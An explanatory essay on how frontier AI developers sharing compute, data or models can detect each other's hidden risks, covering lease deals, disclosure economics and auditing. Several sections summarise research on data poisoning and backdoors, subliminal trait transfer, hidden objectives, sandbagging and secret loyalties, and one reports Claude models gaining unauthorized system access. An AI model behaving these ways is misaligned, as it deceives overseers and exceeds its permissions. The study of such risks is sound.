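# How frontier AI developers that share compute, data or models can verify each other's hidden risks

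## What AI developers share and what they cannot see in each other

Frontier AI developers are the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. They include Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and SpaceX, which absorbed Elon Musk's AI company xAI in February 2026. These companies compete for the same customers, but they also rent each other computing power ("compute"), warn each other about threats, and may come to train models together. Each knows things about its own accidents, security and training data that the others cannot observe. A *hidden risk* is a hazard that a developer knows about or could discover but that its partners cannot see.

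How much a company's hidden risks matter to its partners depends on how closely the companies are tied. One company may rent another's data center, or companies may exchange safety information while keeping their machines and money separate. In a *pool*, developers share compute, data, models or losses, so one member's failure can harm the others.

Renting between rivals now amounts to tens of billions of dollars a year, while exchange happens on a much smaller scale. No full pool among frontier developers is publicly known, so any account of how one would work draws on partial arrangements between AI companies, economic theory, and older industries that learned to share losses, for example through mutuals (insurers owned by the parties they insure).

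### Renting from a rival

The best-documented case is Colossus 1, a data center in Memphis, Tennessee, that xAI built in 2024 to train its chatbot, Grok. On 6 May 2026, Anthropic announced that it would use all of the site's capacity to serve users of Claude, its own family of models, which competes directly with Grok (*Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX*). The deal covered more than 300 megawatts of power and more than 220,000 Nvidia GPUs, the chips that do most AI computation. Three months earlier, xAI's founder, Elon Musk, had called Anthropic "evil" (Roytburg, 2026, *Elon Musk called Anthropic ‘evil’ 3 months ago*).

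Anthropic's deal with SpaceX grew quickly. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic and SpaceX*, compared the two companies' securities filings and found that by June the agreements covered about 325,000 GPUs across Colossus 1 and a newer site, Colossus II. By October the monthly price had more than doubled. Google also signed a lease with SpaceX in June, for about 110,000 GPUs, which it called "bridge capacity" to meet demand for its business AI product (quoted in NewsGhana, *Google Rents AI Compute From SpaceX for US$920 Million*).

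| | Anthropic, June 2026 terms | Anthropic, October 2026 terms | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly fee at full delivery | $1.25 billion | about $3.1 billion | $920 million |
| Total if the lease runs its course | about $44–46 billion | up to $120.5 billion | about $30 billion |
| End date | May 2029 | during 2029 | June 2029 |
| When either side may first give 90 days' notice | after three months | January and March 2027 (two agreements) | after 31 December 2026 |

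The exit clause is good evidence of how far the two sides trust each other. Musk wrote in May that SpaceX had asked for the short term. SpaceX's lawyers then told the US Securities and Exchange Commission that the company could easily redeploy the capacity if Anthropic left, and that its business therefore did not substantially depend on the agreements. SpaceX has since become less independent of Anthropic. In the third quarter of 2026, a single unnamed customer supplied 34.5 percent of SpaceX's revenue, and Bloomberg, citing a person familiar with the matter, identified the customer as Anthropic.

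Musk also wrote on X that SpaceX reserved the right to "reclaim the compute" if Anthropic's AI engaged in actions that harm humanity. Roytburg noted that the press release contained no such clause and that it was unclear whether the contract did. Euronews (2026) could not confirm that the clause existed either.

Suppose the clause exists. It would still be a strange one to enforce, and a comparison with Google's lease shows why. Google could walk away, or pay less, if SpaceX failed to deliver the promised GPUs by 30 September 2026. Both companies can count GPUs. Musk's condition turns on a judgment about harm, with no stated threshold, and to apply it SpaceX would have to know what Anthropic's models had done. Much of that only Anthropic can see. (If the clause does not exist, SpaceX can get nearly the same result more slowly, by giving 90 days' notice once the initial periods end.)

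Anthropic also rents computing power from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which are its investors, competitors and customers. Most of those contracts allow cancellation only for serious breaches that the other side leaves uncorrected, according to Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026). IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* puts Anthropic's total commitments, as of its amended filing of 10 November 2026, at about $900.9 billion, nearly all of it for computing and infrastructure. A company that cannot leave a contract for years has more reason to find out what its partner is hiding, but less leverage to make the partner disclose it.

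Tesla Mag's *SpaceX loue 325 000 GPU à Anthropic pour 1,25 milliard par mois* reports from the prospectus that Anthropic keeps ownership of its content, models and data under the SpaceX agreements. Neither company has publicly agreed to bear the other's losses, so none of this is a pool. Colossus II is closer to a pool than Colossus 1, because SpaceX was training its next model, Grok 5, there when it rented part of the site's capacity to Anthropic. An outage or a break-in at Colossus II could therefore hurt both companies.

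### Exchanging information, and proposals to pool

Rivals that exchange information take on much less risk. The main channel is an agreement among members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to share information about threats and vulnerabilities. A member that passes on a warning loses some secrecy but does not become responsible for what happens at the company that receives it.

The most developed plan for true pooling involves states. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry et al., 2025) proposes that "bridge powers", mid-sized economies outside the United States and China, build frontier models together. By its figures, the United States controls about 75 percent of the world's AI compute, China 15 percent and the European Union 5 percent.

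Their economic argument is that countries can save money by splitting the cost of training a model. That cost is the same however many people use the model, so each country gets the whole model for a fraction of the price. The cost of running a model rises with the number of users, so each country can pay for its own use. Abecassis and colleagues project that the leading training run will cost $6.6 billion in 2028, up from $0.5 billion in 2025, and that the leading cluster of chips will cost $20.6 billion, up from $3 billion.

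Members of the partnership would contribute computing power from facilities such as Jupiter, a German supercomputer with 24,000 GPUs, and five planned European "gigafactories" with more than 100,000 AI chips each. They would split the cost of cleaning data and paying experts to label it, and share datasets that their governments and companies own. Abecassis and colleagues accept that the partnership could begin by renting compute, but warn that renting from outsiders creates vulnerabilities that grow over time.

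This is a proposal, and its members would be governments with their own reasons to cooperate, so it is weak evidence about whether Anthropic and Google would ever agree to something similar. With full pooling like this, if one member contributed bad data or let an intruder into its part of the system, that would damage a model that every member relied on.

### What partners cannot see

Colossus 1 is a mild example of how much more an owner knows than a tenant. In June 2026, about five weeks after the lease became public, Bloomberg reported that SpaceX had struggled to use the site for its own models. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) describes the problems as delays in linking the site to two other campuses more than ten miles away, an aging network, and a mix of chip generations. The mix slows training because the chips work in step, so fast ones sit idle until slow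 ones finish. It matters much less for running a finished model, which is what Anthropic wanted the site for, as Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design* explains. Whether Anthropic knew all this before it signed is not public, but it may well have, and got a usable site that its owner valued less.

Slow chips are a nuisance, and a tenant finds out about them soon enough. The hidden risks that could do a partner serious harm are harder to discover:

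- Unreported incidents. An incident is an event that caused harm, and a near miss is one that could have but did not. On 30 July 2026 Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems, and it later said that it planned an independent review with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Partners can count the incidents that a company reports. They cannot count the rest.
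- Stolen weights. A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and whoever copies them can run the model. A thief who copies weights leaves the originals in place, so the owner may not notice, and an owner who does notice has little wish to advertise it.
- Weak security. In SpaceX's *S-1/A*, the amended prospectus for its stock-market listing, the company told investors that it does not control the security measures of the third parties it uses, and that contractual protections against their failures may prove ineffective. Any company that puts its weights on a rival's machines could write the same sentence.
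- Contaminated data. A training set can contain material that an attacker planted to make the model misbehave, or private and copyrighted material that the developer had no right to use. A partner who receives only the finished model has little chance of finding either.
- Models with unwanted aims. A model may pursue goals that its developer did not intend, and may behave well whenever it is under test. Here the developer itself may be in the dark, which is why the definition of hidden risk includes hazards that a developer *could* find out about. A company that never looks has nothing to confess.
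- Legal and financial liabilities. SpaceX disclosed investigations and lawsuits over allegations that people used its AI products to make explicit images without the subjects' consent, and an Irish inquiry into Grok's handling of personal data. Those are public. A company's private estimate of what such cases will cost usually isn't. SpaceX also wrote that it relies on its own funds to cover losses from cyberattacks, so a partner hoping for compensation would want to know how far those funds stretch.

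### Assertion, selection and care

Companies do disclose these risks, but a partner can do little with the disclosures. SpaceX states in its prospectus that security incidents "have in the past and may in the future" disrupt its work. This statement carries some weight because US securities law makes a company liable for material falsehoods in a prospectus. But it gives no date, count or cost, and it would be true of almost any large technology company, so a partner learns almost nothing from it about SpaceX in particular.

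A *verifiable disclosure* is a statement that comes with evidence the recipient, or a third party the recipient trusts, can check. For example, a landlord who writes that a data center is secure makes a verifiable disclosure if they also give the tenant an outside tester's signed report and let the tenant question the tester. Without evidence that can be checked, the statement is only an assertion.

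By that standard, the known checks behind the Colossus 1 lease look thin. The Decoder's *How Anthropic's 80x growth blew past its own infrastructure* quotes Musk as writing that he had spent a lot of time with senior Anthropic staff to understand how they keep Claude good for humanity, and "was impressed". His public statement mentions only conversations, though he may also have seen documents or test results.

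Partners that must rely on each other's claims about risk face two problems, which economists call *adverse selection* and *moral hazard*. Adverse selection is the tendency of high-risk parties to join an arrangement, and of low-risk parties to leave it, when all are charged the same. If every developer pays the same fee into a shared fund, the most careful one pays for the others' accidents and has a reason to quit, while the most careless one pays less than its risk warrants. Moral hazard is reduced care by a party that does not bear the full cost of its losses. A developer whose partners will cover half the damage from any theft of its model weights has less reason to spend money on guarding them.

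Adverse selection arises because partners do not know how risky a developer already is when it joins. To limit moral hazard, they also need to know how it behaves afterwards, so a single inspection at entry is not enough.

### Three developers with private numbers

A small example makes these ideas easier to follow. Its figures are invented and do not estimate any real company's risk.

Three developers, A, B and C, are thinking of forming a pool. Each has an *exposure*, meaning the expected loss that its hidden risks impose on the pool in a given period, here one year. Each developer's exposure is 10 million, 40 million or 100 million dollars. The three values are equally likely, and one developer's value tells nothing about another's. Each developer knows its own figure and nobody else's. The average is

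(10 + 40 + 100) / 3 = 50 million dollars.

"Expected" means that a possible loss is weighted by its probability. A developer with a 1 percent chance each year of causing a billion-dollar loss has an annual exposure of $10 million. If the chance is 10 percent, the exposure is $100 million. The second developer is ten times as dangerous, but it still causes no such loss in nine years out of ten, so a year without a loss is weak evidence that a developer is safe.

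Each developer therefore looks like a 50-million-dollar risk to its partners, and an outsider would expect the three together to cost the pool 150 million a year. The true expected cost could be anywhere from 30 million, if each developer's exposure is 10 million, to 300 million, if each one's is 100 million. Developer A can make a better estimate than the outsider because it knows its own exposure. It expects a total of 10 + 50 + 50 = 110 million if its exposure is 10 million, and 200 million if its exposure is 100 million.

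Assuming independence makes the pool look better than it is. Real developers buy chips from the same few suppliers and run much of the same software, so a flaw that endangers one may well endanger the others at the same time.

If the pool charges each member the average, 50 million dollars a year, a developer with an exposure of 10 million pays 40 million more than the risk it brings, and a developer with an exposure of 100 million pays 50 million less. The safe developer wants its partners to know its exposure, but the dangerous developer can claim the same figure, and without evidence the partners cannot tell which to believe.

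## How one developer's hidden risk reaches its partners

A developer with an exposure of 100 million dollars harms its partners only if its hazards can spread from its systems to theirs. How they spread depends on what the companies share. For example, a planted document can travel inside a dataset, and an intruder can move from a compute provider's machines to a customer's. A partner can find some of these hazards by checking for them itself, but for others it relies almost entirely on what the first developer tells it.

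### Training data

Most of a language model's training data is text from the public web, where almost anyone can publish. An attacker can therefore plant harmful text in the data, which researchers call *poisoning*. The usual aim is to create a *backdoor*, which makes the model misbehave only when a particular phrase, the trigger, appears in its input.

In October 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested an assumption from earlier studies of poisoning, that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training data. On that assumption large models are fairly safe, because even a tiny percentage of a huge dataset is a lot of text to plant. The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, or weights (Souly, Rando et al., *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison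 Samples*). Larger models got proportionally more text, normally about 20 tokens (word fragments) per parameter. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each dataset to plant a harmless backdoor, which made the model produce gibberish when the trigger appeared.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. In the 13-billion-parameter models, those 250 documents made up about one in every 620,000 training tokens. The same pattern held in fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset. Using 100 times as much clean data barely changed how many poisoned examples the attack needed. One plausible reason is that larger models learn from fewer examples, which offsets the dilution.

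If poisoning a model takes a roughly fixed number of documents rather than a percentage of the training data, the smallest contributor to a shared pool can do as much damage as the largest. The partners would then need to check small contributions as well as large ones.

The study has limits. Thirteen billion parameters is small by frontier standards, and Anthropic says the result concerns simple backdoors that trigger "low-stakes behaviors". Souly and colleagues also did not test whether their backdoors survive post-training, the later training that turns a raw model into a useful assistant. In one of their experiments, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

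Research from 2026 gives mixed results on whether post-training removes the effects of poisoned pretraining data. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, planted a harmful action in models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and then put them through clean post-training. The planted behavior survived and was stronger in the larger models. Standard benchmarks did not reveal it, as the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5 percent and the clean one 58.3 percent. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) tested a milder poison, which shifts a model's preference between two named things, and found that larger models kept less of the effect. After post-training, models with 65 million parameters kept about 40 percent of it, while those with 709 million or 1.3 billion kept less than 15 percent. These models are all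 small and the poisons differ, so it is still unknown whether post-training protects a frontier model.

The rule about a fixed number of documents also doesn't cover every kind of poison. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) studied a poison whose effect did depend on the percentage of training data poisoned, but it passed between different families of models and survived every data filter they tried.

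A partner that receives a dataset can search it for odd or repetitive text, which will catch the clumsier attempts to tamper with it. But the partner has to ask the supplier where each part came from, who was paid to label it, and what the supplier already found and removed, because it cannot learn these things from the text alone.

### Model outputs as training data

Developers also train models on text that other models have written. The model that writes the text is called the teacher, and the model that learns from it is the student. Cloud, Le and colleagues discovered in 2025 that a student can pick up a teacher's traits from text that has nothing to do with those traits, which they called *subliminal learning*. (*Nature* published the work in 2026.)

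*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure, in which researchers instruct a teacher model to love cats and then have it continue lists of three-digit numbers. A filter removes every answer that contains anything except numbers and the marks between them. A student model trains on what remains and never sees the instruction about cats. Yet when asked for its favorite animal, it answers "cat" more often than it did before training. Cloud and colleagues got this result reliably with OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and for some animals with Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba. They also reported that broader misbehavior could pass from teacher to student in the same way, which is why the finding matters outside the field.

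The filter fails because it screens for meaning, and the trait seems to be carried by statistical patterns in the numbers. Cloud and colleagues attribute the transfer to a shared starting point. Suppose teacher and student begin as copies of the same base model, and the teacher then changes slightly. Training the student to imitate the teacher's output, on any subject, moves the student's weights in roughly the same direction as the teacher's moved, so the student acquires the trait too. This does not happen to a student that started from different weights, and in their experiments the trait did not pass between models with unrelated starting points.

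Follow-up studies in 2026 disagree about how robust the effect is. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that attempts to pass three animal preferences between Qwen and OLMo, a model from a different developer, failed in both directions. Qwen students trained on OLMo's numbers named dogs 5.2 percent of the time, down from 10.1 percent before training. Nief and colleagues found the effect fragile even within one model. It disappeared when training changed all of the student's weights instead of a small add-on (a common method called LoRA, which uses less compute), and it mostly disappeared when the opening instructions in the test differed from those in training.

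Then, in October, *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) reported the effect with full training too, and between models with different starting weights, training data and architectures. So a shared base model is not strictly necessary, but it still makes a large difference when the student learns from number lists. The comparison below uses the Pythia family of small open models and covers only the students that showed the preference more strongly than every control student.

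| Teacher and student | Share of runs that beat every control | Median rise in the chance of naming the animal |
|---|---|---|
| Same base model | 97% | 35.3 percentage points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |

One of their other results should worry partners more. A student can also learn from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, which carry far more information than finished text. With that method, Tang and colleagues found no consistent advantage for pairs with the same base model, and a preference passed in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. A rival's customer mostly sees finished text. Companies that train models together have good reason to exchange the full probabilities, because students learn faster from them. (Most of these experiments used models with 160 million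 parameters and tested only harmless preferences, so the size of the effect at the frontier is anyone's guess.)

Today's frontier developers build their own base models, which probably gives them some protection from each other's outputs. They would lose that protection if they trained one base model together and each adapted it.

The receiving company can test its student afterwards, but it has to know what to test for. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that students can pick up traits related to the teacher's, so a test for the teacher's own trait can miss the change. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) offers a more promising method, which identifies acquired traits from the changes in the student's weights and needs no access to the training data. If the method holds up on large models, a partner could run the check without anyone's permission. Until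 then, the most useful facts are which base model the teacher came from and what its developer knows about its behavior, and the developer has to supply both.

### Shared models

A partner that receives a whole model gets whatever training put into it. How much of that the partner can discover depends on its access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines *black-box* access as sending a model inputs and studying its outputs. *White-box* access adds the weights and the model's internal activity. *Outside-the-box* access covers material around the model, such as training data, documentation and logs. Outside evaluators often get only black-box access, and only if the developer agrees.

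In 2025, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues tested how much access helps auditors find a model's hidden objective, in an exercise they called an auditing game. One team trained a model to exploit known errors in reward models, the automatic graders that score a model's answers during training, and not to reveal that objective. Four other teams, who did not know the objective, then investigated the model, and three of them found it (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, *AuditBench*, 2026). According to Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), the successful teams relied heavily on samples of the training data, and the team without the data failed. That team had no access to the weights either, so the game alone cannot show whether the missing data or the missing weights mattered more. The game also involved only four investigating teams and one model.

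Anthropic later had AI agents play the same game many times, which gives more reliable success rates. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, from July 2025, reports that a single agent found the objective in 13 percent of attempts, and pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42 percent. The most important tools were a search of the training data and methods for interpreting the model's internal activity.

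Giving a partner white-box access to a model, including its weights, seems to help the partner find hidden behaviors less than one might expect. Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, and gave an AI investigator different tools and ten guesses per model. With ordinary chat alone, it succeeded 35.5 percent of the time. The best tool, a black-box one that made the model continue many varied pieces of raw text, raised this to 58 percent. Tools that read or altered the model's internals did worse than this one. Success also depended heavily on how a model had learned its behavior. Among models with the strongest training against disclosure, the best tool still succeeded 82.6 percent of the time on those that had learned the behavior from written descriptions, but no tool beat plain chat by more than about two percentage points on those that had learned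 it from example conversations. None of the tools searched the training data.

Risks are much harder to detect when a model conceals its abilities. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), the UK AI Security Institute and its collaborators gave auditors five models, two of which hid their abilities during tests. After 160 hours of work with black-box and white-box methods, the auditors had classified only one model correctly and had wrongly flagged all three that were hiding nothing. When they were allowed to train the models, they classified two correctly, which is still worse than chance. Training on a single correct answer did restore the full abilities of both models that were hiding them. Because it sometimes improved the other models too, this training is more useful to a partner for recovering hidden abilities than for identifying which models are hiding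 them.

Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained models to secretly favor one politician. Five standard black-box methods detected nothing unless the auditor already knew whom the model favored, and even then no method succeeded more than 17 percent of the time on any model. An AI monitor that read the training data picked out planted examples, but was less precise when those examples were rarer.

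Auditors do well against models that make no effort to hide. Anthropic trained three models to sabotage its work, without training them to conceal it, and mixed them with two harmless ones. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) report in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* that a researcher working with an auditing agent classified all five correctly within two hours. Working alone, the agent flagged only one of the three saboteurs, because its summaries buried the evidence in its own transcripts.

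In all of these studies, researchers planted the behavior deliberately. A trait that arises by accident may be easier to find, since nobody trained the model to hide it, or harder, since it may be spread more thinly through the model. Still, the results suggest that a partner working alone has a decent chance of catching a carelessly made model but a poor chance of catching one trained to deceive. Training data helps most in the hard cases, but a partner that sees only the model's inputs and outputs cannot get that data without what *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) calls "the cooperation of the party that holds the model".

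### Shared compute

When companies share a data center, the first protection is *tenant isolation*, meaning barriers that stop one customer's programs from reading or changing another's. The host can give each tenant its own machines, divide the network so that different tenants' machines cannot contact each other, and store each tenant's data separately under its own encryption keys. Putting several tenants on one machine and separating them with software is cheaper, but a single bug in that software can let one tenant into another's programs.

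A developer that rents a whole site, as Anthropic did at Colossus 1, avoids the risk from other tenants but still depends on the host's security. The host usually keeps control of the management system that restarts machines and updates firmware, the low-level software built into the hardware. Someone who breaks into that system can act at a level below the tenant's own defenses. Encryption protects model weights on a disk or in transit, but an ordinary chip has to decrypt them to use them. An attacker who steals a host administrator's password may therefore get close to the decrypted weights, possibly without leaving anything unusual in the tenant's logs.

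A tenant can also put its host at risk. The tenant's AI agents execute code on the host's equipment, and the Claude incidents of July 2026 showed that a model can enter systems without permission. The host therefore needs to know how well the tenant contains its agents, just as the tenant needs to know who holds the host's passwords.

Without the host's help, a tenant can measure speed and outages, look for other machines on its network, and, if the lease allows it, hire testers to attack the barriers from the inside. A failed attack is mild evidence that the barriers work, but it does not reveal a recent break-in at the host or a known firmware flaw that the host has put off fixing.

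Shared buildings also have common points of failure, such as a power supply, a cooling plant or a main network link. When one of these breaks, the host's work and every tenant's work stop at once. Tenants can plan for this if the host shows them the engineering drawings and maintenance records. Without those documents, they may not learn that their backup line runs through the same trench as the main one until someone digs there and cuts both.

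Finally, the host can cut the supply on purpose. The tenant knows from the contract how much notice it should get, but not whether the host is planning to give notice, is short of money, or wants the chips for its own next model. The host can also physically turn the machines off earlier than the contract allows. The tenant can then go to court, but its customers lose service immediately. A tenant that keeps spare capacity elsewhere is less exposed to all of these risks, but spare capacity is expensive and may be impossible to get during a chip shortage.

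### When all the partners fail together

Shared components can carry harm from one company to another. They can also make several companies fail at once, which statisticians call correlated failure.

Suppose that each of three developers has a 5 percent chance of a serious failure in any year. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three happen in the same year is

0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.000125,

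or one year in 8,000. Now suppose that the whole 5 percent comes from one flawed component that all three use, and that when it fails, it takes all of them down. The chance of a triple failure is then 5 percent, or one year in 20. That is 400 times as high, although no single developer has become any riskier.

Real cases lie somewhere in between. Say the shared component fails in 1 percent of years, and each developer also has its own separate 4.04 percent chance of failing, which keeps its total at 5 percent. The chance that all three fail is

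0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0404³ ≈ 0.0101,

about one year in 100. Only a fifth of each developer's risk is shared, and a triple failure is still about 80 times as likely as under independence.

| | Independent | One fifth shared | Fully shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected failures a year, all three together | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Chance that all three fail in one year | 0.0125% | 1.0% | 5% |
| Chance that at least one fails in one year | 14.3% | 12.5% | 5% |
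| Chance of ten years with no failure at all | 21% | 26% | 60% |

The last row shows that a group with a fully shared flaw is nearly three times as likely to get through a decade without any failure as a group whose risks are independent, so its history looks better. A fund that set its reserves by that history would hold far too little money when the flaw appeared.

Such a flaw could be in any of the many things developers share. They use the same chips and software, and they train on much of the same web text, so a poisoned page that gets past one company's filters may get past every company's. A jointly trained base model would be the largest shared component.

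This risk can stay invisible even if none of the three developers is hiding anything. Each knows its own suppliers, software and data sources, and might honestly report a 5 percent risk. They can discover the overlap only by comparing lists, which few competitors want to do.

| Shared resource | Hidden risk | What inspection reveals | What only disclosure reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Planted documents; private or copyrighted material | Odd or repetitive text; crude poisoning | Where each part came from; what the supplier found and removed |
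| Model outputs used as training data | Traits that pass to the student through harmless-looking text | Visible references to a trait; changes in the student, if the tester knows what to look for | The teacher's base model, instructions and known faults |
| Models | Backdoors, concealed abilities and hidden objectives | Behavior that the model makes no effort to hide; sometimes more, with the weights | The training data and methods; the developer's own test results |
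| Compute | Break-ins through the host or another tenant; outages; loss of supply | Speed, outages and weak barriers that a test attack can breach | Past break-ins, unfixed flaws, who holds administrator access, the host's plans for the chips |
| Components that several developers use | One flaw that makes all of them fail together | Each developer's own dependence on the component | Which other partners depend on it |

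## When a developer gains by disclosing and when it gains by silence

A developer that knows about a break-in or a dataset's origins will willingly tell its partners only if disclosure leaves it better off than silence. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed, in separate papers, that disclosure often does. Under the conditions they assumed, listeners draw such bad conclusions from silence that people voluntarily disclose everything.

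### Why silence can give a developer away

*Withholding Verifiable Information* (Shishkin, Titova and Zhang, 2026) explains an argument that economists call *unraveling*. Someone who can prove very good news reveals it, because the listener will respond with a better offer. People with slightly less good news must then reveal theirs, or the listener will assume something worse. The same reasoning applies to each group in turn, until only those with the worst news have any reason to keep quiet. The argument assumes that all disclosures are verifiable, so people can withhold the truth but cannot fake it.

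The three invented developers have exposures of 10 million, 40 million and 100 million dollars a year. Suppose the pool charges a member its true exposure if the member proves it, and the average of 50 million if the member says nothing. The developer with an exposure of 10 million saves 40 million by disclosing, and the one with an exposure of 40 million saves 10 million. Only the developer with an exposure of 100 million prefers silence. Its partners can work this out, so they charge a silent member 100 million even though it has disclosed nothing.

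The vague language about security incidents in SpaceX's prospectus suggests that this doesn't work among AI developers as it does in theory. If it did, partners would hardly need audits. Economists have spent four decades working out why it can fail.

### What stops the unraveling

A developer may stay silent because disclosure costs money, as in Robert Verrecchia's 1983 model. To prove its exposure, an AI developer has to pay outside auditors, take engineers off other work, and perhaps give away trade secrets. Suppose this costs 35 million dollars whatever the exposure, and three developers have exposures of 10, 40 and 100 million. If the pool charges 50 million for silence, the first developer discloses, because it then pays only 10 + 35 = 45 million. The other two stay silent, because disclosing would bring their totals to 75 and 135 million. The partners can now infer that a silent member's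 exposure is either 40 or 100 million, so they charge the average, 70 million. The middle developer still stays silent, because disclosing would cost it 75 million.

A second outcome is stable at the same disclosure cost of 75 million. If partners expect a developer with an exposure of 40 to disclose, they assume every silent member has an exposure of 100 and charge it accordingly. Disclosing then costs the developer with an exposure of 40 less than staying silent.

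| Exposure | Total cost of disclosing | Cost of silence if partners expect only the 10 to disclose | Cost of silence if partners expect the 10 and the 40 to disclose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 70 | 100 |
| 40 | 75 | 70 | 100 |
| 100 | 135 | 70 | 100 |

Which outcome a pool reaches depends on what its members expect of each other. The outcome with more disclosure is more expensive for the developers as a group, because the charges average 50 million either way and a developer with an exposure of 40 spends another 35 million on proof. The pool recovers that money only if it makes good use of what it learns, such as by fixing a hazard or turning away the riskiest applicant.

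A developer may also have no evidence to show, an obstacle that Ali, Kleiner and Zhang (2024), in *From Design to Disclosure*, trace to a 1985 paper by Ronald Dye. Suppose that half of all developers, at every level of exposure, have never run the tests that would prove it, and that proof is free for the rest. Three quarters of the silent developers then have no evidence, with an average exposure of 50, and one quarter are hiding an exposure of 100. The fair charge for silence is

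0.75 × 50 + 0.25 × 100 = 62.5 million dollars.

A developer that can prove an exposure of 100 million saves 37.5 million by staying silent, because it can't be told apart from developers that never ran the tests. If only one developer in ten lacks evidence, the charge for silence rises to 87.5 million and the saving falls to 12.5 million. So a pool can make silence much less profitable by requiring every member to run the tests, even before it requires anyone to share the results.

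Developers also choose which evidence to create. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025) models a sender who starts out uninformed and privately decides what to investigate and then what to show. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) models a sender who publicly commits to one test but can run more in private. The receiver does not know how many more. If the receiver is uncertain enough about that number, and the sender could gain by picking among results, the sender does worse than if it could commit to running only the announced test.

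If a model fails a safety test four times in five, a developer that runs the test ten times has an 89 percent chance of getting at least one pass to show its partners. A partner who sees only the pass has reason to be suspicious, because it cannot tell how many failures came before.

Unlike in the cases so far, good news does not bring a better deal when the recipient can use it against the person who disclosed it. Ali and colleagues give the example of a buyer who proves what a product is worth to her, after which the seller charges her exactly that much. Likewise, an insurer that has no competitors and knows everything about a customer's risk offers a contract barely worth accepting. Ali and colleagues prove that in such settings, where nobody strictly gains by revealing everything, almost any amount of disclosure can be stable, from none to all. A developer that proved to its landlord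 how few other data centers it could move to would be in the buyer's position.

A legislature can also deliberately prevent unraveling. In 2008 the US Congress barred health insurers from basing their contracts on genetic test results, out of concern that customers who were free to disclose their results would in effect be forced to disclose them.

Unraveling can also fail when the recipient has only a few possible responses. Titova and Zhang (2025), in *Persuasion with Verifiable Information*, point out that if a buyer can only buy or not buy, the seller of an excellent product may not mind being confused with the seller of a worse one, as long as the buyer buys. Suppose a pool admits any applicant whose expected exposure is at most 60 million. If everybody keeps quiet, the expected exposure is 50 and everybody gets in, including a developer with an exposure of 100. A safe developer gains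 nothing by proving that it is safe. (If partners expect safe applicants to disclose anyway, a silent applicant again looks like a 100 and they reject it, so this is another case with two stable outcomes.)

When the recipient has three possible responses, hiding can take stranger forms. Shishkin and colleagues imagine a seller whose product is equally likely to have any quality between 0 and 1. The buyer wants nothing if she expects a quality below 0.5, the product alone if she expects at least 0.5, and a more profitable bundle if she expects at least 0.75. If the product alone earns the seller half as much as the bundle, the seller does best by giving the same vague description to products above 0.6875 and to poor ones between 0.25 and 0.3125. The average quality in this group is 0.75, so the buyer takes the bundle even when the product is poor. Shishkin and colleagues conclude that in some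 markets voluntary disclosure serves the recipient much worse than mandatory disclosure would. A pool that finely graded its charges by risk would at least give safe members a reason to prove they are safe.

Partners who treat every silence as an admission will sometimes be wrong. *Coalition-Proof Disclosure* (Gieczewski and Titova, 2026) describes a centrist politician who knows whether the country needs a left-wing or a right-wing policy. If he reveals either, voters replace him with the matching challenger. If he says nothing, they keep him as the safe choice. He wants to stay silent whatever he knows, so his silence gives voters no good reason to think the country needs one policy rather than the other. Two developers with weaknesses in different places could be in the same position if a rival could exploit either weakness.

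### Disclosing on condition

A developer that fears exploitation might still disclose if it could first be sure how its partner would respond. In *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023) study players who can commit to reveal private information only if the other players have made suitable commitments.

Another invented example shows what this could achieve. Access to a host's chips is worth $45 million a year more to a tenant than its next-best option. The tenant's exposure, which here falls entirely on the host, is equally likely to be $10 million, $40 million or $100 million. A host that does not know which must charge at least the average, $50 million, to break even, so the tenant refuses, whatever its exposure is. If its exposure is $10 million, the two companies lose a deal worth $35 million to them combined.

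The tenant could try to rescue the deal by using its security file to prove that its exposure is 10. But it keeps the file private because, if it shared the file, the host could still ask for 45 million, which would leave the tenant with nothing, and the host would also have the file.

Now both companies can make commitments before any file changes hands. The tenant commits to disclose if, and only if, the host has committed to charge a price halfway between the proven exposure and 45 million, and to use the file only to set that price. The host commits to these terms with any tenant that has made this conditional commitment.

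| Tenant's exposure | Price | Gain to each company |
|---|---|---|
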